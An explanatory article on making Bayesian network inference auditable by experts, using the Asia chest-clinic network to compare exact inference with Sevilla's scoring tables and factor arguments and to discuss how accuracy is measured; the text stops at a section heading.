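# Accuracy, scrutability and simulability in interpretable probabilistic models for expert audit

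## Bayesian networks and the three tests of an interpretable version

A Bayesian network is a statistical model of how a set of variables depend on one another. It consists of a graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another usually stands for a direct cause, and a table for each variable. The table gives the variable's probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, which are the variables with arrows into it. A computer can use the graph and tables to calculate the probability of any variable given what is known about the others, such as the probability of a disease given a patient's symptoms. Full inference is this calculation done with the whole network and all the evidence.

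A domain expert can read the probability tables in a Bayesian network. A chest physician with no training in statistics, for example, can judge whether the chance of lung cancer given for smokers is plausible. The step from the tables to the conclusion is much harder to check, and some researchers have tried to replace it with something simpler that experts could audit, such as a list of findings with points to add up or a handful of short arguments. In 2021 Jaime Sevilla, then a researcher at Aberdeen University, suggested three tests for such a replacement. Its results should come close to those of the full inference (accuracy), users should notice mistakes in the reasoning (scrutability), and people should be able to carry out the procedure themselves (simulability).

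### The chest-clinic network

The usual teaching example is the Asia network, from *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures* (Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter, 1988). A patient arrives at a chest clinic with shortness of breath (dyspnoea). The cause may be tuberculosis, lung cancer, bronchitis, several of these or none. A recent visit to Asia makes tuberculosis more likely, and smoking makes lung cancer and bronchitis more likely. A chest X-ray can show that something is wrong but cannot distinguish tuberculosis from cancer. The model has eight yes-or-no variables.

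| Variable | Parents | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to Asia | none | 0.01 |
| Smoker | none | 0.5 |
| Tuberculosis | visit to Asia | 0.05 after a visit, 0.01 otherwise |
| Lung cancer | smoker | 0.10 for smokers, 0.01 for others |
| Bronchitis | smoker | 0.60 for smokers, 0.30 for others |
| Either disease | tuberculosis, lung cancer | 1 with at least one of the two, 0 with neither |
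| Abnormal X-ray | either disease | 0.98 with either disease, 0.05 without |
| Dyspnoea | either disease, bronchitis | 0.9 with both, 0.8 with bronchitis alone, 0.7 with either disease alone, 0.1 with neither |

"Either disease" is a bookkeeping variable. It is true if the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer, and bronchitis does not count towards it.

The probability of one complete description of a patient is the product of one entry from each table. For example, one description is a smoker who has not been to Asia, has lung cancer but neither tuberculosis nor bronchitis, and has an abnormal X-ray and shortness of breath. Its probability is 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 1 × 0.98 × 0.7, or about 1.3%. There are 256 such descriptions, and listing their probabilities directly would take 255 numbers. The network needs 18, four of which are just the zeros and ones in the table for "either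 disease".

None of these numbers describes a real clinic. *Asia*, a worked example for the statistics package MultiBUGS, uses the same conditional tables and introduces the system as "fictitious".

### One exact update

The prior is the probability of something before any observation about the patient, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Half the patients smoke, so the prior for lung cancer is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The same sum for tuberculosis, over patients who have and have not visited Asia, gives 0.0104.

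Now the X-ray comes back abnormal. If the patient has lung cancer, the probability of that result is 0.98. If not, the X-ray may still be abnormal because of tuberculosis, or by false alarm, and the probability is 0.0104 × 0.98 + 0.9896 × 0.05 = 0.0597. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{cancer}\mid\text{abnormal X-ray})=\frac{0.055\times 0.98}{0.055\times 0.98+0.945\times 0.0597}=\frac{0.0539}{0.1103}=0.489$$

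So one abnormal X-ray takes lung cancer from 5.5% to 48.9%.

This is clearer in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is zero at 50%, negative below and positive above. The prior of 5.5% is −2.844 and the posterior of 48.9% is −0.045, so the abnormal X-ray adds 2.80. This is also the logarithm of about 16.4, the ratio of the chance of an abnormal X-ray with cancer (0.98) to the chance of one without cancer (0.0597).

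The log-odds scale is useful because independent pieces of evidence add up on it. Smoking alone raises the probability of lung cancer from 5.5% to 10%, a change of +0.647 in log-odds. For a smoker with an abnormal X-ray, the sum is −2.844 + 0.647 + 2.799 = 0.602, which converts back to 64.6%, the same answer as the full inference. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (Sevilla, 2021) measures the strength of an argument in log-odds because the sign gives the argument's direction, the size gives the amount of evidence, and multiplication turns into addition.

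The addition works here because, in this network, smoking carries no further information about the X-ray once we know whether a patient has lung cancer. Other pairs of findings lack this property.

### Open paths, blocked paths and explaining away

A visit to Asia does not by itself change the probability of lung cancer, which is 5.5% whether or not the patient travelled. After an abnormal X-ray, however, learning that the patient has been to Asia lowers the probability of cancer from 48.9% to 37.1%. Cancer becomes less likely because the visit makes tuberculosis a more likely cause of the abnormal X-ray, raising the probability of tuberculosis from 9.2% to 33.8%.

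A reader can use a rule called d-separation to see from the graph, without any arithmetic, whether learning one variable can change the probability of another. The rule considers every path between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Knowing the value of most variables on a path blocks it. If a test has settled whether the patient has tuberculosis, for example, the path from the visit to Asia through tuberculosis is blocked, and the visit gives no further information about variables beyond tuberculosis on that path. The exception is a collider, a variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head, which blocks the path unless someone has observed it or something downstream of it. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given what is already known.

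The path from the visit to lung cancer runs visit → tuberculosis → either disease ← lung cancer, with "either disease" as the collider. Before the X-ray the path is blocked. The X-ray lies downstream of "either disease", so its result opens the path. (A second, longer route runs through dyspnoea, bronchitis and smoking. It stays blocked until someone records whether the patient is short of breath.)

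Confirming tuberculosis changes the probability of lung cancer more than the travel history does. Given an abnormal X-ray, a diagnosis of tuberculosis lowers the probability of lung cancer from 48.9% back to 5.5%. The X-ray depends only on whether at least one of the two diseases is present, so once tuberculosis is confirmed, the abnormal X-ray is no longer evidence about cancer. If the tuberculosis test is negative instead, the probability of cancer rises to 53.3%. The drop in one cause's probability when another cause of the same observed effect is confirmed is called explaining away. Physicians routinely reason this way, as do people in everyday life.

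Explaining away is difficult to represent with any method that adds up points. The visit to Asia changes the log-odds by exactly 0 without an X-ray and by −0.48 with an abnormal one, so no single number of points can be right in both situations. A simplified version will either be inaccurate in at least one of them or need an addition, such as a row that applies only when another stated finding is also present.

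### Why readable tables do not make a readable calculation

The most direct way to do full inference is to list every complete description of a patient that fits the evidence, multiply out the probability of each, and add the results. Variable elimination gets the same answer with less work by removing the variables nobody asked about one at a time, merging a few tables into a new one at each step. In the X-ray calculation above, summing over the visit to Asia produced the 0.0104, summing over smoking produced the 0.055, and bronchitis and dyspnoea dropped out because nobody had observed them.

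The lecture notes *Junction Trees and Message Passing* work through a harder question on the same network, the probability of lung cancer given the patient's travel, smoking, X-ray and breathing. The rearranged calculation starts by building two new tables. One of them, *F*, holds the chance of dyspnoea for each combination of smoking and "either disease", with bronchitis averaged away. The other, *G*, holds the chance of "either disease" for each combination of travel and lung cancer, with tuberculosis averaged away. The probability of cancer together with the X-ray and breathing results, for a patient with known travel and smoking history, is then

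$$P(\text{cancer}\mid\text{smoking})\times\sum_{\text{either disease}} F\times G\times P(\text{X-ray}\mid\text{either disease})$$

The software uses up *F* and *G* in this last step, and nobody sees them. Computing the answer for every combination of values takes 240 arithmetic operations with the rearrangement and 1,504 without it. The gap grows quickly with the size of the network.

Message passing, also called belief propagation, divides the computation across the graph. Neighbouring parts of the network exchange messages, each summarising what the evidence on the sender's side implies. To compose a message, the sender multiplies its own table by all the messages it has received except the one from the intended receiver, then sums out every variable it does not share with the receiver. Excluding the receiver's message avoids sending its own information back to it. The exchange continues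 until the messages stop changing, and the product of the messages arriving at a variable then gives its posterior.

The result is exact on a network without loops but approximate on one with loops, where an update can travel round a loop and be counted again as new evidence. The Asia network has such a loop, through smoking, lung cancer, either disease, dyspnoea and bronchitis, and it matters once dyspnoea has been observed. One solution is to group the variables into overlapping clusters that form a tree, known as a junction tree, and pass messages between the clusters. Six clusters are enough for this network, and one sweep of messages inwards and another outwards gives exact answers.

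Both algorithms run on tables that anyone can inspect, but neither is easy to follow, partly because the intermediate numbers don't appear in any table that an expert has approved. The 0.0597 in the X-ray example combines the frequency of travel, two rates of tuberculosis and the behaviour of the X-ray machine. A physician could perhaps still recognise it as the rate of abnormal X-rays in patients without lung cancer, and judge whether it is plausible. Further into a bigger network, the intermediate tables range over several variables at once, and it is hard to imagine anyone being able to judge those. The order of elimination is also chosen for computational convenience. Different orders reach the same answer through different intermediate tables, so the calculation contains no single line of reasoning.

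In *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Chubarian and Turán make the same distinction. They regard Bayesian networks as interpretable in that the graph shows which variables depend on which, but they do not find the mapping from inputs to a conclusion, such as from symptoms to a disease, easily interpretable. Sevilla likewise grants that the nodes and parameters have clear meanings but calls large networks "daunting". He had earlier rated variable elimination as transparent but inefficient, and message passing as efficient but opaque. Rating variable elimination as transparent seems fair for a network of eight variables but is probably too generous for one of eighty.

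### The three aims

Sevilla proposed accuracy, scrutability and simulability as possible aims in a blog post of 29 June 2021, which described a prototype for turning a Bayesian network into a scoring table. After six months of work he had a system that produced output, but he wrote that he was unsure what it ought to achieve. He explained each aim in a sentence or so, set no pass mark for any of them, and asked his readers what they thought. Before going further, he planned to show the prototype to researchers in explainable AI and read more about the goals of that field.

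He described accuracy as getting results reasonably close to belief propagation. On a network with loops, however, belief propagation is itself only approximate, so a scoring table could agree with it closely while both were some way from the exact posterior. A better standard is the full inference, computed exactly where feasible. Measuring accuracy requires no human participants, because a program can feed the same evidence to the network and the simplified version and compare the two probabilities.

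Closeness to the full inference differs from predictive accuracy, which is closeness to what actually happens to patients. The Asia network, for example, has no real patients, so a scoring table could reproduce its posteriors exactly without teaching anyone anything about chest disease. Chubarian and Turán, who approximate certain Bayesian networks by decision diagrams, measure a diagram's error against the original network's classifications, not against real outcomes, and weight each input by how often the network would generate it. They also remark that an approximation seems reasonable because learned models are themselves only approximately correct. That is a fair point, and it means that a small departure from the full inference could make the predictions worse or, with luck, better.

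To test scrutability in Sevilla's sense, experimenters deliberately put reasoning mistakes into the network and see whether users can identify them. The word has older and broader meanings in research on explanation. Suppose someone enters the false-alarm rate of the X-ray as 0.50 instead of 0.05. The full inference now gives a patient with an abnormal X-ray a 10.1% chance of lung cancer, where the correct network gives 48.9%. A simplified version with perfect accuracy would also report 10.1%. Accuracy scores cannot catch this kind of fault, because they compare the simplified version with the faulty network. A physician who sees that an abnormal X-ray adds very few points might catch it. Because the mistake is in the network but the user looks at the simplified version, the test also depends on whether the simplification leaves the mistake visible.

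Simulability (also spelled "simulatability") is the one aim that Sevilla tied directly to audit. He asked whether users can follow and replicate the steps of applying the scoring table, so that domain experts could be given the table and check it. In the chest-clinic example, a physician with the table and a patient's findings would select the rows that apply, add their points to the baseline of −2.844, convert the total into a probability, and get the same figure as the software. The physician could do all of this correctly without noticing the mistyped X-ray rate.

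## Turning a Bayesian network into a scoring table or a list of arguments

In both Sevilla's scoring table and its successor, factor arguments, a program gives a number to each path through the network along which evidence reaches the variable someone is asking about (the target), then adds the numbers up. The scoring table contains numbers for every finding that someone might enter, while the later method produces a new list of arguments for each patient.

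### Building the scoring table

Sevilla took the idea partly from scoring systems that learn whole-number points from data, but his prototype gets its points from a finished network. If the target is lung cancer in the chest-clinic network, the program first lists every simple path to lung cancer from each variable that someone might observe. A simple path visits no variable twice, and it may follow the arrows or run against them. Two examples are smoker → lung cancer and visit to Asia → tuberculosis → either disease ← lung cancer.

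Next, the program uses d-separation to list the observations that open each path, beginning with the variable at its start. The path from the visit to Asia also needs an observation of its collider, "either disease", or of the X-ray or dyspnoea, which lie downstream. The visit has two values, and each of the three possible opening variables has two, so this path produces 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 rows. All twelve are context rows, which apply only when another stated finding is also present, so the table can represent explaining away.

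The program then uses a method that Sevilla called delta propagation to calculate how far each row shifts the log-odds of lung cancer. It sorts the rows by the absolute size of the shift, so the considerations that can matter most, for or against cancer, are at the top. For a given patient, the user starts with the baseline of −2.844 and adds the shifts from the rows that apply.

Sevilla's example patient has not been to Asia, is short of breath, and has neither bronchitis nor tuberculosis. The row for "no tuberculosis, with dyspnoea" applies and adds about 0.3 in favour of cancer, because something other than tuberculosis must be causing the breathlessness. The travel history adds nothing, because the tuberculosis result blocks every path from it to cancer.

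### Delta propagation

Each step of delta propagation takes evidence about one variable, X, and one of the network's probability tables, φ, and works out what they imply about a neighbouring variable, Y:

$$\delta_Y=\frac{\sum_{\text{all but }Y}\phi\cdot\delta_X}{\sum_{\text{all but }Y}\phi}$$

Here δ stands for a set of weights, one for each value of a variable. If we have observed the variable, the observed value has weight 1 and the others have weight 0. The sums run over every variable in the table except Y, which is called marginalising. The top line is ordinary message passing, and the bottom line marginalises the same table without the evidence.

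The path from smoking to lung cancer has a single step. For a smoker, the top line gives 0.10 for cancer and 0.90 for no cancer. Used directly, these weights would make smoking look like strong evidence against cancer, with a log-odds of −2.20, simply because most smokers do not have lung cancer. The bottom line adds the rows for smokers and non-smokers, giving 0.11 for cancer and 1.89 for no cancer. Dividing the top line by the bottom gives 0.909 and 0.476, a ratio of 1.91 to 1, or +0.65 in log-odds. Without this division, every row would count the rarity of cancer again, although the baseline already includes it.

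If the path runs through a collider, the program first multiplies the table by the evidence about the collider, in both the top and the bottom line. For a visit to Asia and an abnormal X-ray, it passes the evidence of the visit forward to tuberculosis and the X-ray result back to "either disease", then calculates how much the change in tuberculosis matters given the X-ray result.

The drawback of the division is that adding up the rows of a table gives equal weight to every value of the variables being summed out, however rare. Half the patients in this network smoke, so equal weights happen to be correct for smoking, but they are badly wrong for tuberculosis, which about 1% of patients have. Applying the formula to four rows of the lung cancer table shows the difference.

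| Finding | Change in log-odds by delta propagation | Change by full inference |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| Bronchitis | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| Visit to Asia, when the X-ray is abnormal | −0.21 | −0.48 |
| Abnormal X-ray | +0.64 | +2.80 |

The X-ray's figure of 0.64 would be right in a clinic where half the patients had tuberculosis, because an abnormal X-ray there would be weak evidence of cancer. In the actual network, the table would give a patient with an abnormal X-ray and no other findings about a 10% probability of cancer instead of 48.9%. This error is unusually large, but it affects the most useful test in the model. Sevilla reported a median error of 0.15 in log-odds over all possible inputs to this network. He wrote at the time that he did not yet have a clean explanation of delta propagation.

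### Interactions that the table misses

Sevilla also warned that the tables could not handle every kind of interaction between variables, and gave noisy-OR networks as an example. In a noisy-OR table, each cause that is present has its own chance of producing the effect, and the effect is absent only if every cause fails. Suppose an effect has a 10% chance of occurring when neither of two causes is present, and each cause produces it 80% of the time. The probability is 82% with one cause and 96.4% with both. In log-odds, the first cause adds 3.71 and the second adds only 1.77, so a table that gave each of them 3.71 points would put the probability with both at 99.5%. The procedure creates context rows only where a path contains a collider, and there is no collider between a cause and its direct effect, so the table has no row for the smaller number.

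The table can also split one piece of reasoning in two. Sevilla pointed out that the rows for "either disease is present" and "tuberculosis is present, and so is either disease" belong together, but the program lists and scores them separately. If a patient has both an abnormal X-ray and dyspnoea, the rules as he stated them would also let the program score the travel history twice, once for each finding that opens its path.

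In all of these cases, a list of separate considerations is easy to read, but some considerations only make sense in combination, and the procedure has no test for which ones.

### How earlier systems traced the evidence

Programs had been tracing evidence through Bayesian networks for almost thirty years before Sevilla's prototype. The best known is INSITE, which Henri Suermondt built for his 1992 thesis at Stanford. *Explaining Inference on a Population of Independent Agents Using Bayesian Networks* (Šutovský, 2013) describes it in detail. INSITE deletes a finding, recalculates the target's probabilities and measures how much they changed. Ideally it would do this for every subset of the findings, because two findings may matter only together. But the number of subsets doubles with each extra finding, so when the full search would take too long, INSITE deletes findings one at a time and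 then checks whether the ones it kept account for most of the change.

INSITE then looks for the chains through which the important findings affect the target. It discards a chain if the evidence barely changes one of its variables, unless that variable is a collider, which can pass evidence between its parents without changing much itself. Next, it deletes arrows from the network one at a time to see whether the evidence still reaches the target. The results can be hard to interpret because deleting an arrow may also change the target's prior, and one arrow may belong to several chains.

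BANTER, a tutoring program for medical diagnosis, instead starts with no findings and adds each one alone (Haddawy, Jacobson and Kahn, 1997). In one example, a 41-year-old woman has acute abdominal pain and the question is whether she has gallstones. The prior probability is 12.8%. Guarding (tensed abdominal muscles) alone would raise it to 17.5% and her age alone would raise it to 17.2%, while all her findings together raise it to 22.7%. BANTER also reports how a finding is connected to the diagnosis. In this case, gallstones cause inflammation of the gallbladder, which causes guarding. It does not show how the separate effects of guarding and age combine into the final figure.

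Neither deleting findings nor adding them one at a time is a reliable way to measure their importance when findings interact. In the chest clinic, BANTER's calculation would give a visit to Asia no importance for lung cancer, because the visit alone doesn't change the probability of lung cancer. Deleting the visit from a record that also contains an abnormal X-ray raises that probability from 37.1% to 48.9%, so INSITE could detect the visit's influence. Haddawy and colleagues give a case where INSITE fails. Two findings each raise the probability of a hypothesis from 10% to 80%, and together they raise it to 81%. Deleting either one makes almost no difference, so INSITE flags neither, although the diagnosis depends on them.

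BANTER ranks the paths by their weakest link. It measures how much the finding changes each variable on a path and takes the smallest change as the path's strength. By default it considers only paths shorter than seven, and it shows at most five. Sevilla found the weakest-link measure somewhat ad hoc. The measure also includes changes that reach a variable by other paths, so a weak path can get a high score because it shares most of its variables with a strong one.

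Almond, Madigan and Mosurski (1997), in *Graphical Explanation in Belief Networks*, used the weight of evidence, a measure from the statistician I. J. Good:

$$W(H:E)=\log\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The weight of evidence, in natural logarithms, is the change that a finding E produces in the log-odds of a hypothesis H. The program draws the evidence as a band along a chain of variables. The band's width shows how much evidence could get through if the next variable were known for certain, and an inner band shows how much gets through. Experts can see where evidence is lost more directly than with INSITE or BANTER.

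The weights add up to the right total, but each one depends on the order in which the user enters the findings. If the abnormal X-ray comes first, its weight is 2.80 and the weight of the visit to Asia is −0.48. If the visit comes first, its weight is 0 and the X-ray's is 2.32. Both orders give the same posterior, and there is no reason to prefer either weight for the X-ray. The method also needs a single path between each finding and the target, so a network with loops must first be converted into a tree-like form.

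Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, adapted INSITE's deletion of single findings for hospital use. They replaced INSITE's distance measure, because it is undefined when a probability it divides by is zero, and allowed continuous variables. Their explanation has three levels: the important findings for and against the prediction, the unobserved variables through which the evidence passes, and the effect of each finding on each of those variables. For a trauma patient at risk of a bleeding disorder, it might list the patient's chest injury and low score on a coma scale, and add that the evidence acted through tissue injury and tissue perfusion. This is probably the most practical of the older methods for a doctor with little time, but it does not score the separate routes the evidence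 takes or show that one finding matters only because of another.

Other researchers turned the network into a diagram of arguments, such as the support graph, which connects all the available evidence to the target through a series of inference steps, each with one or more premises. Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, object that it puts everything into a single argument, which does not separate the effects of the different premises. An expert can't tell which finding or which route through the graph had the most effect on the target.

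### Two paths from the same variable

General-purpose tools for explaining models raise a different difficulty. SHAP, one of the most widely used, divides the credit for a prediction among the input variables. If we learn that a patient has bronchitis, the probability of shortness of breath rises from 43.6% to 80.8%. Because bronchitis is the only finding, SHAP gives it credit for the whole increase.

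Bronchitis, however, is linked to dyspnoea by two paths. It causes dyspnoea directly, and it also suggests that the patient smokes, which makes lung cancer, another cause of dyspnoea, more likely. Sevilla notes that SHAP can detect that bronchitis is important but does not directly show which path matters more. In this network, the direct path accounts for almost all of bronchitis's influence. If bronchitis were not evidence of smoking, the probability of dyspnoea would still be 80.6%.

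Scoring each path separately matters for an audit because an expert may accept one path and reject the other. If a physician thinks the network overstates the link between smoking and bronchitis, a single score for bronchitis doesn't show how that link was used. Two scores, each listed with its path, would show the disputed step and how little the result depends on it.

### Factor arguments

Sevilla therefore attached the scores to parts of the network. A factor is a table that assigns a number to each combination of values of some variables. Both the network's probability tables and the weights δ in delta propagation are factors. A factor argument is a diagram without directed loops that leads from one or more observed variables, through some of the probability tables, to the target. Unlike a path in the scoring table, it can have several starting points and can split and rejoin.

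The program works out the effect of an argument one table at a time. If a table φ receives evidence Δ₁ to Δₙ about n variables, its step effect on a further variable Y is

$$\text{StepEffect}=\frac{\sum_{\text{all but }Y}\phi\cdot\Delta_1\cdots\Delta_n}{\sum_{\text{all but }Y}\phi}$$

This extends the delta formula to handle several pieces of evidence at once. If more than one table in the argument points to the same variable, the program multiplies their step effects. Repeating this from the observations to the target gives the argument effect, a weight for each of the target's values. The argument strength for an outcome is the logarithm of the ratio of that outcome's weight to the average weight of the other outcomes. It is the shift in log-odds that the argument would produce in someone who initially considered all the outcomes equally likely.

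Suppose a patient has an abnormal X-ray and no tuberculosis. The probability of an abnormal X-ray is 0.98 with either disease and 0.05 with neither, so the first step gives "either disease" weights in that proportion, scaled to 0.9515 and 0.0485 so that they add up to one. The next step combines these weights with the tuberculosis result. Without tuberculosis, "either disease" is true exactly when the patient has lung cancer, so the weights pass to lung cancer unchanged. The strength of the argument is log(0.9515/0.0485) = 2.98. Full inference gives the same increase in the log-odds of cancer, raising its probability from 5.5% to 53.3%.

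If the patient also has bronchitis, the program produces another argument, that bronchitis is evidence of smoking and smoking causes lung cancer, with a strength of 0.26. Adding both arguments to the baseline gives −2.844 + 2.976 + 0.257 = 0.389, or 59.6%, which again agrees with the full inference. The program can also write the arguments as sentences, with words in place of numbers. In the 2024 version, a shift above 10 in log-odds becomes "certainly", above 1 "strongly", above 0.5 "moderately", above 0.1 "weakly", and anything smaller "tenuously". A reader with only the sentences can judge whether each step is sensible but cannot reproduce the 59.6%.

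The agreement in this example is partly due to a lucky choice of patient. The step effect, like delta propagation, gives equal weight to the values of unobserved variables, so the X-ray alone still has a strength of 0.64. Adding the negative tuberculosis test raises the argument's strength from 0.64 to 2.98, but in the full inference the same test raises the total only from 2.80 to 2.98. An expert who compared the two arguments would conclude that the tuberculosis test was decisive, when nearly all of the strength came from the X-ray.

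Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of the step effect is "purely heuristic" and has no clear semantics. The number does not correspond to a well-defined probability or likelihood ratio, although it can coincide with one. They do show that an argument has zero strength if its observations are d-separated from the target within the part of the network the argument covers. For example, the absence of tuberculosis, taken by itself, correctly scores zero as evidence about lung cancer.

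### When two arguments have to be one

The program still has to decide whether to present two findings together. Jeroen Keppens, who works on legal evidence, had distinguished convergent arguments, which support a conclusion independently, from linked ones, where the strength of each depends on the other. Sevilla makes this distinction calculable by defining two factor arguments as independent if multiplying their separate effects gives the same result as calculating their combined effect in a single diagram.

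Sevilla and colleagues illustrate this with an AND network. Someone tosses two fair coins, A and B, and a third variable, C, is true only if both land heads. The prior for C is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Learning that A is heads multiplies the odds by 3, to 1 to 1, which is correct because C now depends only on B. Learning that B is heads also multiplies the odds by 3 if we consider it alone.

When both coins are known to be heads, the two separate arguments multiply the odds by 9, from 1:3 to 3:1, which gives a probability of 75%. The true probability is 100%. The joined argument gives this answer because its effect is 1:0, which rules out C being false. No fixed score for a single head could make the separate arguments correct for both one head and two. A score of 3 is correct for one head, but reaching certainty with two would take an infinite score, which would make C certain after just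 one. The program therefore has to present both heads as a single argument.

Most findings in a network interact a little, so a program that required exact independence would merge nearly everything into one unreadable argument, much like a support graph. Sevilla therefore uses approximate independence. The program compares the findings' combined effect with the product of their separate effects, and treats the findings as independent if the difference is within a chosen threshold. For a yes-or-no target, the difference is the gap in log-odds. For a target with more than two outcomes, it is the largest such gap for any outcome.

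The two paths from bronchitis to dyspnoea are not strictly independent, but Sevilla finds that they are approximately independent within a threshold of 0.03, so the program can list them separately with almost no loss of accuracy. In his worked examples he uses a threshold of 0.5, which is fairly loose, since a gap of that size can move a probability from 50% to 62%. A higher threshold gives the expert simpler arguments to read but a less faithful total.

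Because the test uses step effects, it has the same faults they do. Treated separately, the abnormal X-ray and the negative tuberculosis test have strengths of 0.64 and 0, against 2.98 for the joined argument. The gap of 2.33 is far above the threshold, so the program merges them. Full inference gives a gap of only 0.18, and the same threshold would have kept them separate. Presenting the two together is reasonable here, since ruling out tuberculosis does strengthen the case for cancer, but the program merges them mostly because of how the formula treats unobserved tuberculosis.

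### The search and its limits

To find the arguments for a patient, the program first lists all the simple paths from the observed variables to the target, except those that pass through another observed variable. It then joins the paths in every combination that does not create a directed loop. For each combination, it tries every way of splitting it into smaller arguments. If any split reproduces the joined effect to within the threshold, the program drops the combination, because its parts do not need to stay together. Sevilla calls the combinations that are left proper arguments. Finally, the program removes any argument contained in a larger one and sorts the rest by strength, so that the user can look at just the top few.

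The number of simple paths can grow factorially with the number of variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of paths. Twenty paths can be joined in 1,048,575 ways, and a single combination of five paths can be split in 51 ways. The program therefore accepts limits on path length and on the number of paths joined. With 20 paths, joining at most three produces 1,350 combinations, and joining at most two produces 210.

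Sevilla needed both limits for ALARM, a network of 37 variables for monitoring patients under anaesthesia. In one example he entered 19 observations and asked about a blood clot in the lung. He limited paths to a length of seven and combinations to three paths. The limits make the search feasible, but the program may miss an interaction because it never tried the right combination. To compensate, it then tests the listed arguments in pairs and merges any dependent pair, until none is left.

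This repair weakens the method's guarantee. Every pair of arguments on the final list is approximately independent, but three arguments could still interact in a way that checking pairs would miss. The merged arguments may also be larger than necessary, because the program does not check every way of splitting them. Sevilla and colleagues recommend joining at most two paths, because higher limits took much longer without noticeably improving the results. Shorter arguments also tended to be stronger in their tests, which suggests that an expert loses little when the program leaves out the longer ones.

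Even with these restrictions, they consider the method suitable only for networks of around 20 categorical variables with few interlocking loops. The chest-clinic network is well within these limits, but ALARM, which anaesthetists might actually want to audit, is larger than they recommend.

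## Accuracy: how closely the simplified version matches the full inference

A scoring table or a list of arguments produces a probability, as does the full inference, so a program can compare the two probabilities for any number of patients. The result depends heavily on which patients the tester includes and how the tester measures the gap, and the same table can look excellent on one measure and useless on another.

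### Ways to measure the gap

Let *p* be the probability from the full inference and *q* the one from the simplified version. The absolute probability error is the distance between them, |*p* − *q*|. The absolute log-odds error is the distance after converting both to log-odds:

$$\left|\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}\right|$$

The two measures differ most for rare events. If the full inference gives 0.1% and the table gives 1%, the probability error is only 0.9 percentage points but the log-odds error is 2.31. If they give 50% and 60%, the probability error is 10 points and the log-odds error is 0.41. A doctor with one patient would probably care more about the second error, but someone planning a screening programme for a million people would care more about the first, because it makes the expected number of cases ten times too high.

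A log-odds error of *d* changes a probability by at most tanh(*d*/4), and the change is largest when *p* and *q* are equally far from 50% on opposite sides. An error of 0.15 therefore changes the probability by at most 3.7 percentage points, an error of 0.5 by at most 12.4, and an error of 1.63 by at most 38.6. However, a small error in probability can be an unlimited error in log-odds. A patient known to have neither tuberculosis nor lung cancer has a 0% probability of lung cancer, which is minus infinity in log-odds, so any finite number of points gives an infinite error. A tester has to cap such cases or leave them out.

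Rank correlation does not measure the size of the errors. Spearman's version ranks the cases by *p* and by *q* and compares the two rankings, with a score of 1 if they are identical. A table that doubled every log-odds, turning 10% into 1.2% and 90% into 98.8%, would still have a rank correlation of 1 with the full inference.

Finally, a tester can check whether the two versions lead to the same decision. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2012) describes a model common in medicine, in which a clinician treats a patient if the probability of disease exceeds a threshold, the point at which treating and not treating seem equally good. An extended model has two thresholds, with further testing recommended between them. For a clinician who works this way, an error matters only if it moves the probability across a threshold.

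### Confirmed tuberculosis and the one-row table

The chest-clinic network shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose a table has one row for each finding, and each row holds its exact value from the full inference. An abnormal X-ray adds 2.80 to the log-odds of lung cancer and a normal one subtracts 3.85. The result of a tuberculosis test, taken alone, does not change the log-odds of lung cancer, so both of its rows are 0.

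If a patient with an abnormal X-ray turns out to have tuberculosis, explaining away returns the true probability of lung cancer to 5.5%. The table still gives 48.9%, because it adds 2.80 for the X-ray and 0 for tuberculosis to the baseline of −2.844. The results for the four possible combinations of these two findings are as follows.

| X-ray | Tuberculosis | Share of patients | Full inference | One-row table | Probability error (points) | Log-odds error |
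|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | confirmed | 1.0% | 5.5% | 48.9% | 43.4 | 2.80 |
| Abnormal | ruled out | 10.0% | 53.3% | 48.9% | 4.4 | 0.18 |
| Normal | confirmed | 0.02% | 5.5% | 0.12% | 5.4 | 3.85 |
| Normal | ruled out | 89.0% | 0.12% | 0.12% | below 0.01 | 0.01 |

Which patients have the largest error depends on the scale. In probability, the error is largest for patients with tuberculosis and an abnormal X-ray. In log-odds, it is largest for the very rare patients with tuberculosis and a normal X-ray. The mean probability error depends on how the four combinations are weighted, and this can make the same table look bad or very good. The mean is 13.3 points if all four count equally, and 0.9 points if each is weighted by its probability in the network.

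Whether an error changes a decision depends on the decision threshold as well as the size of the error. Suppose a clinic orders a biopsy when the probability of lung cancer is at least 50%. For the patient with tuberculosis and an abnormal X-ray, the table leads to the same decision as the full inference despite an error of 43 percentage points, because 5.5% and 48.9% are both below the threshold. For the patient whose tuberculosis test was negative, it leads to a different decision, although the error is only 4.4 points. At a threshold of 30%, the decision differs for the first patient but not for the second. Across all patients, the table agrees with the full inference for 90% at the 50% threshold and 99% at the 30% threshold.

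Adding a context row fixes the main failure. The row "tuberculosis confirmed, when the X-ray is abnormal" needs a value of −2.80, which cancels the points for the X-ray and brings the total back to 5.5%. This reduces the unweighted mean error from 13.3 to 2.4 percentage points but doesn't change any decisions at the 50% threshold.

The repair also applies only to the X-ray. Shortness of breath alone adds 0.68 to the log-odds of lung cancer, but only 0.03 once tuberculosis is confirmed, because tuberculosis also explains the breathlessness. If the patient has all three findings, the repaired table gives a 10.3% probability of lung cancer, while the full inference gives 5.7%. Adding a second context row of −0.64 corrects this difference.

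Sevilla's prototype does create context rows for tuberculosis. Delta propagation assigns −0.64 to the combination of confirmed tuberculosis and an abnormal X-ray. This cancels the +0.64 it assigns to the abnormal X-ray, so the patient with both findings correctly gets 5.5%. A tester who checked only this case would not notice that the table badly underrates an abnormal X-ray on its own.

### The chance that more evidence would change the decision

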